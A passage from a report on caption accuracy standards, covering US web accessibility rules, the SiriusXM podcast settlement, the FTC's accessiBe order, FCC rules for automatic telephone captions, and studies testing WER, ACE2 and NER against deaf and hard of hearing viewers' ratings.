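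LoPresti found no other percentage for caption quality in federal law. Some people who quote the figure may still have taken it from a source other than the FCC, since captioning companies and advocates had proposed rates between 98.5 and 100 percent during the FCC's rulemaking, years before the example appeared.

A 99 percent accuracy standard for recorded videos is less strict than the FCC's best practices for offline captions, which give no percentage and call for captions to be verbatim and "error-free". An hour-long lecture at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words, so 99 percent accuracy allows 90 errors. A university may still want the number in a contract because it provides a clear reason to reject bad work, but the contract then has to say how to count errors.

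### Public websites and the 2024 rule

In April 2024, the Justice Department required the websites and apps of state and local governments to meet WCAG 2.1, levels A and AA, and it could have set a minimum accuracy rate for captions then. The rule covers council meetings, emergency announcements and courses at public universities. The Department's guidance, published in the eCFR, sets out the arguments about automatic captions.

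Public bodies pointed out that the automatic captions in Zoom cost them nothing beyond the licence, while human captioners were expensive and hard to book. Other commenters replied that in a courtroom or virtual classroom, a wrong word or speaker's name can change the meaning just when a deaf person has to respond. But if governments had to hire a captioner for every event, they might put fewer meetings online, which would exclude people who can't easily travel to them. Commenters suggested compromises, such as using automatic captions by default and providing a human captioner on request, or hiring captioners for graduations and other large events and using software for private meetings and courses.

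The Department adopted none of these and refused to specify an accuracy rate or a captioning method. It accepted that automatic captions were "currently not sufficiently accurate in many contexts" and cited W3C's advice that they need checking. But it thought detailed requirements could soon become outdated because the technology was changing quickly. This is a better argument against prescribing a method than against setting an error limit. A rule that requires stenographers makes no sense once software is as accurate as they are, but an error limit can apply to both. An error limit can become too lenient as technology improves, like Canada's French-language minimum of 85 percent accuracy, but it doesn't stop anyone from using better technology.

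A county that streams its meetings with unedited automatic captions can't be sure whether it complies with the web rule. W3C's advice suggests that it doesn't, but the Justice Department only encourages governments to use that advice. A deaf resident can still ask for live captioning by a person (CART) under the effective communication rule, which applies separately. This only helps people who know to ask early enough for the county to book a captioner.

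Governments serving 50,000 people or more originally had until 24 April 2026 to comply. Four days before that date, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave them until 26 April 2027. Smaller governments and special districts, such as water authorities, now have until 26 April 2028. The Department said it had overestimated the staff and technology available to governments, and it worried that they would be sued. One member of Congress had written that generative AI could not reliably make science and mathematics materials accessible without human oversight. In 2024 the Department had cited improved technology as a reason for the original dates.

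Disability organisations opposed the delay, arguing that the rule had already been under consideration for 14 years. The dates could change again, and Healthcare Law Insights (2026) reports that the Department also plans to reconsider parts of the rule. The duty of effective communication applies in the meantime.

### Podcast transcripts from SiriusXM and Pandora

The latest settlement accepts automatic speech recognition (ASR) as the normal method and limits human checking to selected shows. In December 2021 the National Association of the Deaf (NAD) and several deaf and hard of hearing people sued SiriusXM, Stitcher and Pandora for offering podcasts without transcripts. Their complaint, *NAD vs Sirius Stitcher and Pandora* (2021), argued that software could write the transcripts but that a person had to correct the words and label the speakers, a task it called "minimally burdensome".

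The parties filed a proposed consent decree on 16 November 2026. *SiriusXM and Pandora Agree to Provide High-Quality Podcast Transcripts* (Maccarone, 2026), an announcement by the plaintiffs' lawyers, lists its terms. Transcripts of podcasts that the companies own or license must identify speakers, describe laughter, music and other sounds, and have proper punctuation and paragraphs. The companies must add names and specialist terms from particular shows to custom dictionaries. Each year they must also evaluate their transcripts and look for the best available transcription vendor. People will correct the automatic transcripts of 30 podcasts that the plaintiffs choose from the 50 with the most revenue.

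The announced terms don't include an accuracy rate. Like the clause in the Harvard and MIT decrees, the yearly search for a better vendor ties quality to what the market can supply. Choosing shows by revenue probably directs the human work to podcasts with large audiences, but a small medical podcast full of drug names, whose listeners will depend on the dictionary, may need it more.

Under the agreement, the four individual plaintiffs will receive $5,000 each, the NAD will receive $15,000, and $1.465 million will go towards legal fees, costs and monitoring, according to *SiriusXM Podcast Accessibility Case Ends With $1.5 Million Agreement* (Harrison, 2026). The companies deny liability. The decree will last three years from the day the judge signs it.

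### The case against accessiBe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, challenged advertising claims about automated accessibility. The company accessiBe sold accessWidget, a plug-in that it said used AI to make any website comply with WCAG. The law firm Fredrikson quotes an advertisement in which accessiBe promised that the product would allow "every business to meet ADA and WCAG compliance in 48 hours" for $490 a year. The FTC alleged that accessWidget had failed to make basic parts of some websites accessible, including menus, images and recordings.

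The FTC's final order of April 2025, approved 3–0, requires accessiBe to pay $1 million. It bars the company from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website WCAG-compliant or keep it compliant, and from presenting paid reviews as independent opinions.

accessiBe had promised compliance for every site, so failures on some sites were enough to contradict the claim, and the FTC didn't have to decide how many errors an accessible website may contain. This approach would be harder to use against a company that merely calls its automatic captions "WCAG-compliant", since WCAG sets no accuracy figure for captions. A promise of 99 percent accuracy is easier to test, provided the company says how it counts errors and what kind of recordings it used.

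The order restrains the seller, but its customers still have their own legal duties. Fredrikson reports that scores of companies using accessiBe have faced lawsuits over inaccessible websites. A city that buys automatic captions on a similar promise takes the same risk, because the Justice Department's rule makes public bodies responsible for what contractors post for them.

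## Captioned telephone calls, where automatic captions came before an accuracy standard

In the United States, a national fund pays companies to caption telephone calls, at a per-minute rate the FCC sets, whereas a city or university that needs captions buys them itself and is responsible for their quality. The FCC could therefore stop paying for bad phone captions, a power it lacks over television captions. In 2018 it agreed to pay for captions that software writes without human help, and in 2020 it proposed limits on their errors and delay. Software now captions most of the call minutes, but the FCC has not set the limits.

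Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service serves people who can speak but have difficulty hearing on the phone. They listen with the hearing they have and read the other person's words on a screen. They pay nothing, because telephone companies contribute a percentage of their revenue to the fund that supports the service. The law behind it, Title IV of the Americans with Disabilities Act, calls for a service "functionally equivalent" to a hearing person's ability to talk by phone. That goal favours better captions whatever they cost, but the law also tells the FCC to provide the service "to the extent possible and in the most efficient manner", which favours cheaper ones.

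### A caption that needs an answer

A television viewer who falls behind can still follow the rest of the programme, but someone on the phone usually has to reply within a second or two, and a late caption leaves the other person waiting in silence. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, published *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* in 2024. The report notes that each culture has its own expectations about the pause between turns, and that captions may arrive too late to be useful.

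Unlike television viewers, callers can also ask the other person to repeat something, so gibberish is less harmful on the phone. But they have no reason to ask when an error reads fluently. In one of the MITRE group's examples, the captions drop the word "not" from "I am not allergic to penicillin", and the reader may act on the caption.

### Software without a human assistant

Until 2020, a person the FCC calls a communications assistant worked on every captioned call. Most were respeakers, and some were stenographers. Use of the service grew from about 29 million minutes in 2011 to 362 million in 2017. By then the fund was paying $1.95 a minute, while providers reported average costs of $1.23.

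In June 2018 the FCC cut the rate and ruled in the same decision that ASR could caption calls without a respeaker. The FCC's *IP CTS Modernization and Reform* (2018) gives four practical reasons: software is faster than a respeaker, it costs much less, no stranger listens to the call, and captions continue when a storm closes a call centre. The FCC added that the law is technology-neutral and that respeakers already depended on speech recognition.

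That last argument is as weak here as it was when Canada's regulator used it against small stations. Without a respeaker, the software has to transcribe the caller directly, despite an accent, a poor line or a television in the background.

The FCC referred to improvements in ASR but set no accuracy figure that providers had to reach. Applicants had to show that they would meet the existing minimum standards for telephone relay services. Those standards required captioning to start within ten seconds on 85 percent of calls but set no numerical limits on errors or delay in the captions. FCC staff could grant a conditional certification, monitor how the service performed and ask for data.

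Sprint, a telephone company, asked the FCC to reconsider. TDI and ten other organisations commented on the request in *Sprint Corporation's Petitions for Clarification and Reconsideration*. They wanted a technology-neutral procedure for certifying providers, with public consultation first. The FCC nevertheless began granting conditional certifications in 2020. The share of minutes captioned by software alone rose from about 15 percent in July 2021 to 85 percent in December 2023.

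### Two limits with the numbers left blank

In September 2020 the FCC proposed a maximum average delay and a maximum average WER but left both figures blank. The draft rule, reproduced in the FCC's *Captioned Telephone Services Quality Metrics* (2021), lists them as "[X.X] seconds" and "[XX.X%]". The FCC asked the public what the figures should be and how to measure compliance.

Delay was the harder of the two to define. Captions can appear quickly with a mistake that the assistant or the software corrects a few seconds later. Measuring delay to the first version of a word rewards providers for showing a guess, while measuring it to the corrected version rewards them for leaving mistakes alone, because each correction lengthens the measured delay. The FCC recognized both problems but didn't choose between the measures. Its draft offered a partial answer. It would assess accuracy on the captions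 that reach the user within the permitted delay, so a wrong guess would count as an error unless the correction arrived in time.

The providers wanted to count only "major errors", those that significantly alter, obscure or reverse the meaning. The FCC doubted that different people would classify errors the same way, and it expected extra cost and more disputes. It also noted that minor errors distract readers and make them work harder. As a compromise, it asked about either giving minor errors less weight or setting one limit for major errors and another for all errors. Separate limits would have caught captioners who made a few major errors as well as those who made many minor ones.

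The FCC could base its error limits on what users need or on what providers already achieve. Limits based on need require research into how many errors people can tolerate in a natural conversation. To save time, the FCC suggested starting with current performance, perhaps the average provider's error rate, and resetting the limits later. A limit set at the average would put some providers out of compliance immediately, while one set at the worst provider's rate would not require any provider to improve.

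The FCC also asked whether one provider's technology should set the standard for the others. Tests showed that fully automatic captions could appear within one or two seconds. Limiting the delay to about that long would come close to what conversation requires, but it could exclude human assistants, who are slower and sometimes more accurate.

### Who tests, and what happens after a failure

The FCC tentatively concluded that providers should not measure their own accuracy, because the FCC would then have to supervise each company's method. It considered running the tests itself or using a body chosen jointly by the providers. The test calls would include different accents, background noises and bad connections, and assistants would not be able to recognise them as tests. The FCC also proposed publishing each provider's results. This testing system would have been stricter than the Canadian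 television rules, which let broadcasters choose the samples.

The FCC suggested retesting a failing provider every week and withholding payment until its captions passed. The alternatives it offered were to give the provider time to fix its captions before payment stopped, or to use a compliance ladder like the one for television. Withholding payment would work much faster than the ladder. But a company without income may stop captioning calls, and its users would then lose their telephone service. A rule that withholds payment therefore needs a way to move users to another provider.

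### The MITRE working group

MITRE brought the parties together in February 2023, and they met every two weeks. Five of the group's eleven voting seats belonged to companies in the captioned telephone business, three to organisations of deaf and hard of hearing people, two to researchers at Gallaudet University and the Rochester Institute of Technology, and one to an association of captioners. No company that relied on software alone had a vote, although one, CaptionMate, supplied an alternate member.

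The members agreed unanimously that no single measure reflects quality for every user, that future limits should apply equally to software and human assistants, and that the quality required for functional equivalence "may not be achievable today". The group ran no tests, so the last point was the members' judgement in 2024. But the organisations representing users voted for it as well as the companies, which had an interest in modest expectations.

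The MITRE group advised setting limits based on what is feasible, tracking how far those limits fall short of equivalence, and reassessing them regularly to narrow the gap. Regular reassessment is easy to neglect, as Canada's unchanged French-language minimum shows. The Global Alliance of Speech-to-Text Captioning, the captioners' association, had a similar concern, warning that a minimum at the lowest achievable level would exclude millions of people who need better captions.

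The group chose WER as its accuracy measure until a better one is found. Members representing ten of the eleven seats supported a package of WER, a delay measurement and two surveys, one of punctuation and formatting and one of information such as laughter or a dial tone. Members representing seven seats then approved a statement by the Global Alliance opposing the use of WER alone. Six of those seven seats had also backed the package, so WER was a compromise that most of its supporters thought inadequate by itself.

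Their reasons are clear from the group's scoring rules. A telephone number counts as one word, so a wrong digit is penalized the same as writing "hour" for "hours". The rules do avoid some pointless penalties by letting a captioner leave out "um", write "cannot" as "can't" or spell a name as it sounds.

The group discussed VIME, a measure made for telephone calls, which sorts errors into visible, invisible, minor and essential ones. A visible error is noticeable and confuses the reader. An invisible error changes the meaning but leaves a grammatical sentence that fits the conversation. Essential errors are plausible but wrong details, such as dates, addresses, sums of money and names. These categories suit telephone calls because they separate errors a caller can ask about from those that pass unnoticed. But VIME has no agreed weights, and two judges may classify the same error differently.

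The MITRE group wrote that a replacement for WER must match users' opinions more closely, give the same score when someone repeats the test, work equally well on different kinds of call and be affordable for hundreds of samples. Preferably, the public should also be able to understand it. The group warned that a new measure with scores between 97 and 99 percent could make services with word accuracy of 85 to 95 percent look better than they are. People can already misread NER scores this way.

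The group went further than the FCC on testing. It wanted recordings of natural, unscripted conversations in about the same mix as real calls, with extra weight for emergencies. Speakers would include old people, children under eight and people with deaf accents. An independent organisation would keep the recordings secret while they were in use and publish results with their margins of error. Privacy rules make it hard to find out what real calls are like, so even a careful mix would be partly guesswork.

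The MITRE group did choose a way to measure delay. The measurement ends when the first caption for a word appears, even if that caption is wrong, and testers record corrections separately. If someone says "apples" and the screen shows "oranges", the delay ends when "oranges" appears. This rewards speed, so the accuracy test has to catch the wrong guesses. The group left open whether that test should score the first version, the final one or both.

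After sixteen months the group still had no figure for the acceptable level of error or delay, and it listed both as subjects for research. It had not surveyed a large sample of users, which it called "a significant weakness". It expected users' needs to differ, since someone discussing medication with a doctor may need accuracy most, while someone taking a sales call may care more about speed. Its first recommendation was to send the work to an accredited standards organisation, because federal policy prefers voluntary consensus standards to rules an agency writes for itself. That would add another stage before any limit could apply.

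### Separate payment rates

Eight weeks after the report, the FCC changed the rates it paid for captioned calls. Since July 2021 it had paid $1.30 a minute for every call, whether or not a person helped with the captions. The FCC's *TRS Fund Support for Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024) set out the costs and the new rates.

| Dollars per minute | Software alone | With a human assistant |
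|---|---|---|
| Average cost, 2023 | 0.60 | 1.04 |
| Projected average cost, 2024 | 0.65 | 1.32 |
| Old rate | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| New rate, first year | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| New rate from July 2026 | 0.95 | 1.35 plus yearly adjustments |

At 2023 costs, a provider kept 70 cents of the old rate on each automatically captioned minute and 26 cents on each minute with an assistant. Providers therefore had a strong reason to use software even for callers who would have preferred a person. The FCC observed that human help remained more common at providers that let users choose than at those that chose for them. Some of the rapid move to ASR reflected providers' decisions, although many users also chose it when they could.

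Several parties asked the FCC to settle the quality measures before it changed the rates. It refused, because it could tell without an accuracy score that it was paying more than double the cost of automatic captions. This was reasonable, and delay would have prolonged the incentive to drop human assistants. But the FCC needs a score to oversee the new rates. It said it might revise them if providers added assistants mainly to collect the higher payment, without making captions significantly more accurate, and it has no standard test that would show this.

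In the meantime, the FCC relies on proxies for quality. It pays the higher rate only when an assistant attends to a single call and corrects errors, rather than just watching the text. It also pays a supplement for minutes captioned by assistants who earn at least $17.20 an hour, reasoning that better pay probably produces better captions.

### A right to a human assistant

In May 2024, TDI, the National Association of the Deaf and the Hearing Loss Association of America petitioned the FCC about what happens when automatic captions fail during a call. According to Rolka Loube's *FCC Seeks Comment on a Petition to Require a Communications Assistant Option* (2024), they asked the FCC to require every provider to let users switch to a human assistant at any point, to stop certifying providers that use only automatic speech recognition until it has written that rule, and to finish its technology-neutral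 standards.

The petitioners mainly argued that competition between providers can't fix a call in progress. Someone whose captions turn to nonsense while a doctor is speaking can't change provider before the next sentence, and people in prisons and emergency shelters may have no choice of provider. The petitioners also argued that ASR makes more errors with accents, dialects and speech affected by illness, and that people with such speech are more likely to live and work in noisy places.

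The providers disagreed about letting users switch, according to TDI's *Reply Comments of Accessibility Organizations* (2024). CaptionCall, Hamilton Relay, Ultratec and CapTel supported it. ClearCaptions agreed that ASR alone wasn't ready for every call, but it preferred to have its own software decide when a person should take over. It thought that users, especially older ones, might find the choice confusing or choose badly. Nagish, which captions with software, objected to the cost of setting up call centres and said that callers could already choose between providers. CaptionCall offered to look into selling its assistants' work to companies without their own, which would reduce that cost.

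The petitioners called it offensive to suggest that users couldn't judge when they needed help. They are right about visible errors, since readers can tell when a caption makes no sense. But a reader who doesn't notice an error has no reason to switch to an assistant. Software that detects a noisy line or an uncertain transcription might transfer the call before the reader notices a problem, although it can miss failures too. A provider with assistants could let users switch and also transfer calls automatically.

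The dispute also exposed a weakness in the 2020 draft. ClearCaptions reported that 89 percent of the automatic calls it evaluated in June 2021 had an accuracy of 95 percent, which means about one call in nine fell short. Nagish reported an average of 95 percent in laboratory tests. TDI replied that the distribution of errors matters as well as the average.

Both limits in the draft rule are averages. Suppose a provider captions nine calls with a WER of 3 percent and a tenth, with a caller who has a strong accent, at 30 percent. Its average is 5.7 percent, which is better than a provider with 6 percent on every call. Yet one of its users could hardly follow the conversation, and if that user's relatives all have the same accent, most of the user's calls may be like this. A limit on the share of bad calls, or separate limits for groups of speakers, would reveal the problem.

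In its payment order, the FCC declined to prejudge the petition. TLPC (2024), the law clinic that represented the petitioners, was still waiting for a decision that autumn.

### Still no limit in 2026

The FCC has not filled in the two blanks. In a notice adopted in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), more than five years after the proposal, the FCC said it was still developing quantitative standards for captioned calls. The notice concerns text relay, a related service for people who type their side of a call. The FCC asked whether text relay needs a stricter accuracy limit, because most of its users depend entirely on the text, while most users of captioned calls also hear some of the call. It also asked whether every text relay provider should have to offer a human assistant.

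The FCC continues to certify providers without the standards. Global Caption applied to provide captions by ASR alone, and consumer groups urged the FCC to examine the application carefully (TDI, *FCC Filing Application of Global Caption Inc*). The FCC granted the company a conditional certification in 2024 and extended it for another year in June 2026 (FCC, *Extension of Conditional Certification of Global Caption, Inc*, 2026). The certification covers captioned calls in prisons and jails, where the petitioners had warned that users can't pick another provider.

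Callers may switch to captions built into ordinary smartphones before the FCC decides how to treat them. In *Analog Telecommunications Relay Service Modernization* (2026), the FCC asked whether these captions make a separate relay service unnecessary, whether phone makers should then have to meet minimum standards, and whether it has the legal power to impose them. If callers switch before it answers, the FCC will lose the option of withholding payment, because the fund doesn't pay for built-in captions.

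## Testing the scores against deaf and hard of hearing viewers

Regulators that have required, published or proposed caption scores all assumed that captions with better scores serve viewers better. Few researchers had checked this by scoring captions and asking viewers to rate the same ones. In 2026 Thompson and colleagues tested WER, ACE2 and NER this way at Gallaudet University, whose students are mostly deaf or hard of hearing. All three scores predicted viewers' opinions of broadcast captions fairly well but were much worse at predicting opinions of ASR captions. Delay lowered ratings far more than the choice between broadcast and ASR captions did.

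### What earlier tests found

Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017) tested ACE on 30 deaf and hard of hearing people with an average age of about 24. They took 45 sentences from a staged business meeting and prepared two captions for each, using errors that a weak speech recogniser had made. Both captions had the same number of errors, but one had a much worse ACE score. Participants saw the correct sentence above the two captions and rated each caption on a ten-step scale from "useless" to "useful". The median gap was 2.5 points in favour of the caption with the better ACE score.

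The researchers also calculated correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. ACE correlated with the ratings at 0.74 and WER at only 0.11. That comparison was unfair to WER, because every caption in the test had a WER between 20 and 30 percent, too narrow a range to track the differences in the ratings. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that when two captions have the same number of errors, readers care which words are wrong.

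*How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* tested broadcast captions in a pilot with 22 deaf and hard of hearing people, who watched short clips with the sound off. They gave broadcast captions an average of 3.1 out of 7 and professionally prepared ones 5.3, which is only "good" on that scale. Half the viewers thought they had seen errors in two of the four professional clips.

In the main experiment, 54 deaf and hard of hearing people and 17 hearing people rated 36 clips of 20 to 40 seconds. The team removed the delay from the broadcast captions so it wouldn't affect the ratings. When captions appeared in blocks, WER correlated with the ratings at 0.36 and ACE2 at 0.63. When they scrolled, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.53. Ratings of individual clips could differ greatly from the scores. One clip from a Fox station had a WER of 52 percent and received 5.4 out of 7 as block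 captions, while another from the same station had a WER of 22 percent and received 2.4. The paper concludes that none of the measures reliably predicted which of two clips viewers would prefer. But only about eight people rated each version of a clip, so part of the mismatch was probably due to chance.

### Seventy clips, each captioned four ways

For the 2026 study, Thompson and colleagues chose 70 clips of up to two minutes each from live television in Washington. The clips covered news, finance, sport, talk shows and competitions. Each had four versions. One kept the broadcast captions with their original delay, and another retimed them to match the speech. The other two used new captions from AppTek, a company that supplies ASR to American broadcasters, shown in time with the speech in one version and about two seconds late in the other.

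Each of the 216 participants watched 16 different clips, four in each version, and could adjust the captions, replay the clip and turn the sound on or off. After each clip they rated the quality of the captions and how much they understood, from 1 to 7. Because 86 people took the survey twice, the team collected 4,832 ratings of each kind, or about 17 for each version of a clip. Most people who signed up online had to join a five-minute video call before taking the survey, because paid surveys attract impostors and AI can now fill them in automatically.

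| | Broadcast captions | ASR captions |
|---|---|---|
| Average WER (lower is better) | 33.8 percent | 17.2 percent |
| Average ACE2 (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Average NER score (higher is better) | 95.3 | 94.3 |
| Clips with an NER score of 98 or more | 11 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Quality rating without delay | 5.09 | 5.20 |
| Quality rating with delay | 3.66 | 4.81 |
| Understanding without delay | 5.65 | 5.70 |
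| Understanding with delay | 4.74 | 5.49 |

By the usual pass mark of 98, 59 of the 70 broadcast clips and 66 of the 70 ASR clips were substandard. Yet viewers rated both kinds slightly above 5 when the captions were on time, about what the pilot's viewers had given professional captions. The pass mark may be stricter than viewers need, at least in its American version. Viewers may also have learned to expect poor captions. One deaf participant in the 2024 experiment found captions with mistakes acceptable because good ones were "not possible" on live television.

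The team then compared each clip's scores with its average quality rating, using only the versions without delay.

| Strength of correlation with ratings | Broadcast captions | ASR captions |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| ACE2 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| NER | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The score accounts for 40 to 47 percent of the differences in ratings for broadcast captions, but only 8 to 15 percent for ASR, as measured by the squared correlation. A regulator could therefore learn little from an ASR clip's score about whether viewers liked it.

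ACE2's result on broadcast captions matches the 2024 one, but it no longer does better than WER. WER takes the least work and did as well as the two measures that weight errors by importance. Thompson and colleagues think their larger sample made the correlations less sensitive to individual clips. This is plausible, since each clip had about twice as many ratings as in 2024. NER was no better than WER either, although it takes far more work and covers more kinds of error. But the test measured only agreement with ratings. NER evaluators also record which errors are false statements, information that WER doesn't provide.

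### Why no score is technology-neutral yet

Thompson and colleagues set two conditions for a technology-neutral measure. It must not favour one captioning method over another that viewers like equally well, and it must separate good captions from bad ones whichever method produced them. They conclude that WER, ACE2 and NER meet neither condition.

The bias would affect which captions a regulator accepted. By the team's published scores for each clip, 51 of the ASR clips would pass a WER limit of 20 percent, but only 17 of the broadcast clips would. With a minimum NER score of 98, 11 broadcast clips and 4 ASR clips would pass. Viewers saw almost no difference between the two kinds when neither was delayed. The regulator's choice of measure would therefore decide whether stenographers and respeakers or the companies that sell ASR looked better.

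The bias arises because WER counts every word of the passages missing from broadcast captions as an error, but does not count the missing speaker labels and misplaced punctuation in ASR captions, for which NER deducts points. One broadcast news clip passed NER with a score of 98.85 despite a WER of 26.6 percent, while an ASR talk-show clip with a WER of 2.2 percent failed with 97.18.

NER's average bias is small, and viewers would disagree with it less than with WER's. But when many clips score just below a pass mark, a small difference in scores can change the result for many of them. The averages also hide large differences between types of programme. Averages calculated from the published scores were 96.0 for broadcast captions and 90.2 for ASR on competitions, but 94.5 and 96.7 on financial programmes. Viewers also preferred ASR for finance by a wide margin. They gave sport low ratings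 with either kind of caption, and none of the scores reflected that.

The weak correlations for ASR might have a statistical cause. Scores that vary little tend to correlate weakly, and WER and ACE2 varied less across the ASR clips than across the broadcast clips. This can't explain the result for NER, because NER scores varied more across the ASR clips. A better explanation may be that NER deducts points for missing speaker labels even when viewers can see who is talking. In the 2024 experiment, some participants worked out the speaker from the picture, which is possible only if captions are on time, as all the captions used to calculate the correlations were.

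The conclusion needs qualifying because the team didn't know how broadcasters had made their captions, and some may have come from ASR. The study therefore compares what channels broadcast with one company's software, and the bias may depend more on the kind of error than on the technology. If a stenographer caught every word but never marked a change of speaker, WER and NER scores would probably have the same bias as they do for ASR. This would still be a problem for a regulator, because different captioning methods tend to make different errors.

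### How NER had ranked people and software

Most earlier evidence on whether ASR captions had caught up with human ones came from evaluators and did not include viewers' ratings. Romero-Fresco and Fresno report four such comparisons, and *Fit for What Purpose* (Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen, 2025) added a test of Lexi, AI-Media's ASR product.

| Captions scored | Human average | ASR average |
|---|---|---|
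| Eight clips from Sky, 2018 | 97.0 | 95.7 |
| Three American clips, 2020 | 99.1 for stenographers, 98.6 for respeakers | 96.3 |
| Three American broadcasts, 2021 | 99.4 | 96.3 |
| Nine Canadian broadcasters, 2019–2021 | 98.9 | 97.3 to 98.3, depending on broadcaster and year |
| Lexi, 2025 | Not tested | 98.6 |
| Gallaudet's 70 clips, 2026 | 95.3 for broadcast captions | 94.3 |

Until 2021, human captioners had a higher average score than ASR in every comparison. Their averages were good except for that of the Sky respeakers, which fell below the pass mark because two sports clips scored under 94. In Canada, 60 percent of the ASR samples scored below 98. However, 52 of the 55 ASR samples from two broadcasters reached 98 in 2020–2021, after one began loading newsroom scripts into the software and the other had an employee compile phonetic spellings of names.

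The Lexi test used clips that GALMA normally uses to certify human captioners, such as school lessons, lectures and interviews. Lexi's English captions averaged 99.03 before the evaluators counted wrong speaker labels and 98.56 afterwards. The score for a primary-school science lesson fell from 99.0, which is "very good", to 97.9, which is a fail. A fast podcast conversation among four online celebrities failed either way, scoring 97.4 before and 95.3 after. The evaluators graded most wrong labels as minor errors but noted that they could have graded many as standard errors, which would have lowered the scores further.

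Those choices help explain why the Gallaudet clips scored so much lower. The evaluators used the stricter American version of NER, which follows style guidelines from 2008, when stenographers set the standard. They also scored captions as received through a home cable connection, and equipment faults before that point may have damaged them. Thompson and colleagues ask whether American captions have become worse, but they can't separate a decline from the difference in channels. Their 2024 recordings contained no captions from Vitac, the highly rated company that commissioned the 2020 test. The last row of the table therefore doesn't show that scores have fallen three or four points since 2021.

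Viewers' ratings cast doubt on Romero-Fresco and Fresno's judgement that even ASR captions scoring above 98 gave viewers a "significantly worse" experience than human ones. They attributed this to ASR reproducing every word at the speaker's speed, which is too fast for many people to read. But viewers rated ASR captions on American television the same as broadcast captions, and higher when both had their usual delays. This may not hold in Europe, where human captions leave out more words. According to Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen, they omit only 6 or 7 percent of the words in the United States, but 15 percent in Britain and 33 percent in Spain. A Spanish viewer would therefore notice a much greater change when switching to verbatim ASR.

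Thompson and colleagues believe theirs is the first study to compare NER scores with viewers' judgements. That claim depends on what counts as a comparison. CCAA's *Live Captioning Research Project Final Report* (2024) explains that Canadian caption users wanted their own survey because there was so little research on how people react to live captions. Romero-Fresco and Fresno write that the Canadian trial found NER in line with the needs that survey identified. This support is less specific than a correlation between scores and ratings of the same clips, so it doesn't show how well a score of 97 or 99 predicts what a viewer thinks. The gap matters most in Canada, which the CRTC says is the only country that uses NER to regulate captions.

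### Delay cost more than errors

Replacing broadcast captions with ASR halved the average WER and raised the quality rating by 0.11 points. Removing the delay from the broadcast captions raised the rating by 1.43 points. ASR also introduced errors that WER doesn't count, so the first comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, but no plausible correction would make the two effects similar.

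Even the two-second delay reduced ASR ratings by 0.39 points. Broadcast delays averaged 8.5 seconds, and in both cases ratings fell by a little under 0.2 points per second of delay. Clips with longer broadcast delays also had larger falls in ratings (correlation 0.55). Viewers' ratings of their own understanding fell less than their ratings of quality. Thompson and colleagues call delay a much easier target for regulators than accuracy, and they recommend checking every stage between the captioner and the viewer's screen for added delay.

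Thompson and colleagues could not say how much delay is acceptable, because they tested a two-second delay and whatever delays the broadcasters produced, with none planned in between. The study therefore supports shorter delays in general, but it can't show that Ofcom's recommended average of 4.5 seconds or Canada's limit of six seconds is the right threshold.

The effect of delay on ratings depended on hearing status. The team divided participants into 126 deaf, 57 hard of hearing and 28 hearing people, and left out five who gave other answers. Hard of hearing viewers rated broadcast captions about two points lower with the delay than without it, a much larger drop than among deaf viewers. Hearing participants also minded delay more than deaf ones did. Someone who catches part of the speech has to combine the words they hear with different words on the screen. One participant described giving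 up on reading and relying on hearing, "which we know is not reliable". Deaf viewers have no sound to conflict with the text, although they can still see a crowd cheering before the captions explain why. The 2024 paper cites BBC research, which similarly found that people who use their hearing tolerate errors and delay far less.

Age mattered less than the researchers expected. They thought people under 35, who grew up with automatic captions on YouTube, would be more forgiving of ASR. Younger viewers favoured ASR more than older viewers when captions were on time, but the difference was smaller when captions were late.

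Participants also commented on the tradeoff between delay and accuracy. One wrote that captions with mistakes were easier to follow than delayed ones, "unless a large chunk was missing entirely". Another preferred incomplete captions that kept pace with the speaker to better ones that lagged. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kuhn and colleagues, in which deaf and hard of hearing people preferred verbatim captions with a short delay to edited ones with a longer delay. These participants also appreciated human editing if it added little time.

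Completeness may matter more than timing or accuracy. In 2019 the Hearing Loss Association of America surveyed its members about live news captions, and Gallaudet researchers analysed 534 of their comments. Missing captions were the biggest concern, followed by timing and then accuracy. The commenters weren't a random sample, and they were describing whole bulletins, where captions can disappear for minutes. A half-minute clip can't reproduce gaps that long.

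### What viewers' ratings can't detect

Thompson and colleagues judge the scores against viewers' ratings. Ratings are the right evidence on delay, readability and whether captions are pleasant to use. They are weaker evidence on whether captions are true or complete, since a deaf viewer may give a 7 to a fluent caption that contains a false figure.

Missing passages, the main fault of the broadcast captions, raise the same problem, because viewers who hear nothing can't always tell that a sentence is missing. Hard of hearing and hearing participants, who could notice such gaps, preferred ASR more strongly than deaf participants did. In the 2024 experiment, too, hearing people complained more about errors in broadcast captions. The lower WER ranking of the broadcast captions may therefore have been partly correct, and the ratings may have been similar partly because many viewers couldn't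 notice the omissions. That would reduce the bias that the team attributes to WER, but the correlations for ASR would still be weak.

A quiz on the content of each clip would have helped to settle this, but the team asked only how much viewers thought they had understood. Those answers correlated with the quality ratings at 0.72, so they add little independent evidence. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that a quiz measures something different and argue that viewers' own experience should come first. That is reasonable for an evening talk show, but for a storm warning a regulator would also want to know whether viewers understood the street names correctly.

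The choice of clips probably made the captions look better than those on everyday television. The team discarded clips with garbled captions and avoided divisive political and religious subjects. Short clips also don't capture the fatigue of reading bad captions for an hour. However, they give viewers less context for guessing what a wrong word should have been. Clips under a minute long received about the same ratings as those of one to two minutes, but that range is too narrow to show whether longer viewing would change the ratings.

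The participants don't represent all caption users. About 77 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, and 87 percent rated their own English as high. People who read slowly may want condensed captions more than this group did, and might judge verbatim ASR more harshly. Hard of hearing people and people who don't sign were underrepresented. Since hard of hearing viewers disliked delay most, a more representative sample would probably have penalised it more. The overall averages also include the 28 hearing participants, 13 percent of the sample.

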